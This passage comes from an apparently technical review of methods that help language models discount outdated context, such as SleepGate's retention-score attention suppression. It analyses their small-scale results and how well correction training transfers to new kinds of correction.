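*Learning to Forget* proposes changing the model's architecture as well as its training. The method, SleepGate, is named for the idea that the brain weakens some memories and consolidates others during sleep. At intervals, one component identifies stored entries that a later entry has replaced. Another gives each entry a retention score, *r*, between 0 and 1. In the full design, the model keeps entries with high scores, merges those with medium scores into summaries and deletes the rest.

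The experiments added 5 × log *r* to each entry's attention score, where *r* is the entry's retention score, and did not delete or merge any entries. This multiplies the entry's weight by *r*<sup>5</sup> before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. For a retention score of 0.01, that factor is one ten-billionth.

The test was also very small. The basic model had about 793,000 parameters, roughly a ten-thousandth as many as Llama 3.1 8B, and learned only artificial sequences in which one item took up to 30 successive values, a simplified version of Wang and Sun's task. SleepGate gave the latest value in 97.0% of cases with 10 values, 73.5% with 15, and 16.5% with 30. With 30 values, 62% of its answers were outdated.

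Five comparison models all scored below 18%, but these scores are weak evidence about interference. The ordinary model was right only 8% of the time even when the item had just one value, so it had barely learned the task. SleepGate scored 82.5% in that case, and forgetting old values cannot explain its advantage because there were none to forget. It was trained on gradually longer sequences, which may explain part of the difference.

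*Learning to Forget* offers two explanations for the collapse at 30 values. Small remainders of attention to many old values could add up, or the method might fail to tell so many similar entries apart. The second is more likely. If all the values started with equal scores and 29 old ones each kept a ten-billionth of their weight, the old values together would have only about three billionths of the current value's weight. The method probably failed to give the old values low retention scores.

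### Suppression, removal and new kinds of correction

All of these experiments left stale content in place when the trained model was in use. StateWise, Intent-OPSD and the training on retractions are meant to make the model less affected by it. Training on cleaned histories may also lead the model to write fewer premature answers, so less stale content builds up. SleepGate suppressed attention to old entries directly, and only its untested version would delete them.

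Suppression and deletion both depend on correctly identifying what is out of date. SleepGate treats an entry as outdated when a later one concerns the same thing. In the onion example, "two bags" comes after "four bags", so the method could suppress the correct number after the user rejects the change. Unlike deletion, suppression leaves the original text available if the system makes a mistake.

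The two accounts differ more on whether training should transfer to new kinds of correction. If proactive interference is the problem, training the model to favor the current item over older ones should help whenever they share a cue. Practice with currencies should then help with blood pressure readings, but not necessarily with conclusions that rest on a retracted fact. If continued influence is the problem, practice in revising such conclusions should help with new stories and subjects, but do little for long lists of values.

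There is some evidence that training transfers between similar corrections. After supervised training, a ban on digits and a fixed number of sentences were among the rules Llama relapsed on most. Neither rule had appeared in its training, but preference training more than halved relapse on both. However, both were formatting rules, like those in its training. Training on the priority puzzle should have transferred if the models had learned to reassess evidence in general, but it produced only small and uneven gains.

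A sharper test would be to train one copy of a model on updated values and another on retracted facts, then give both copies all five kinds of correction. The results on rejected proposals would be especially informative, because a model that had only learned to prefer the latest value would do worse on them while doing better on updates.
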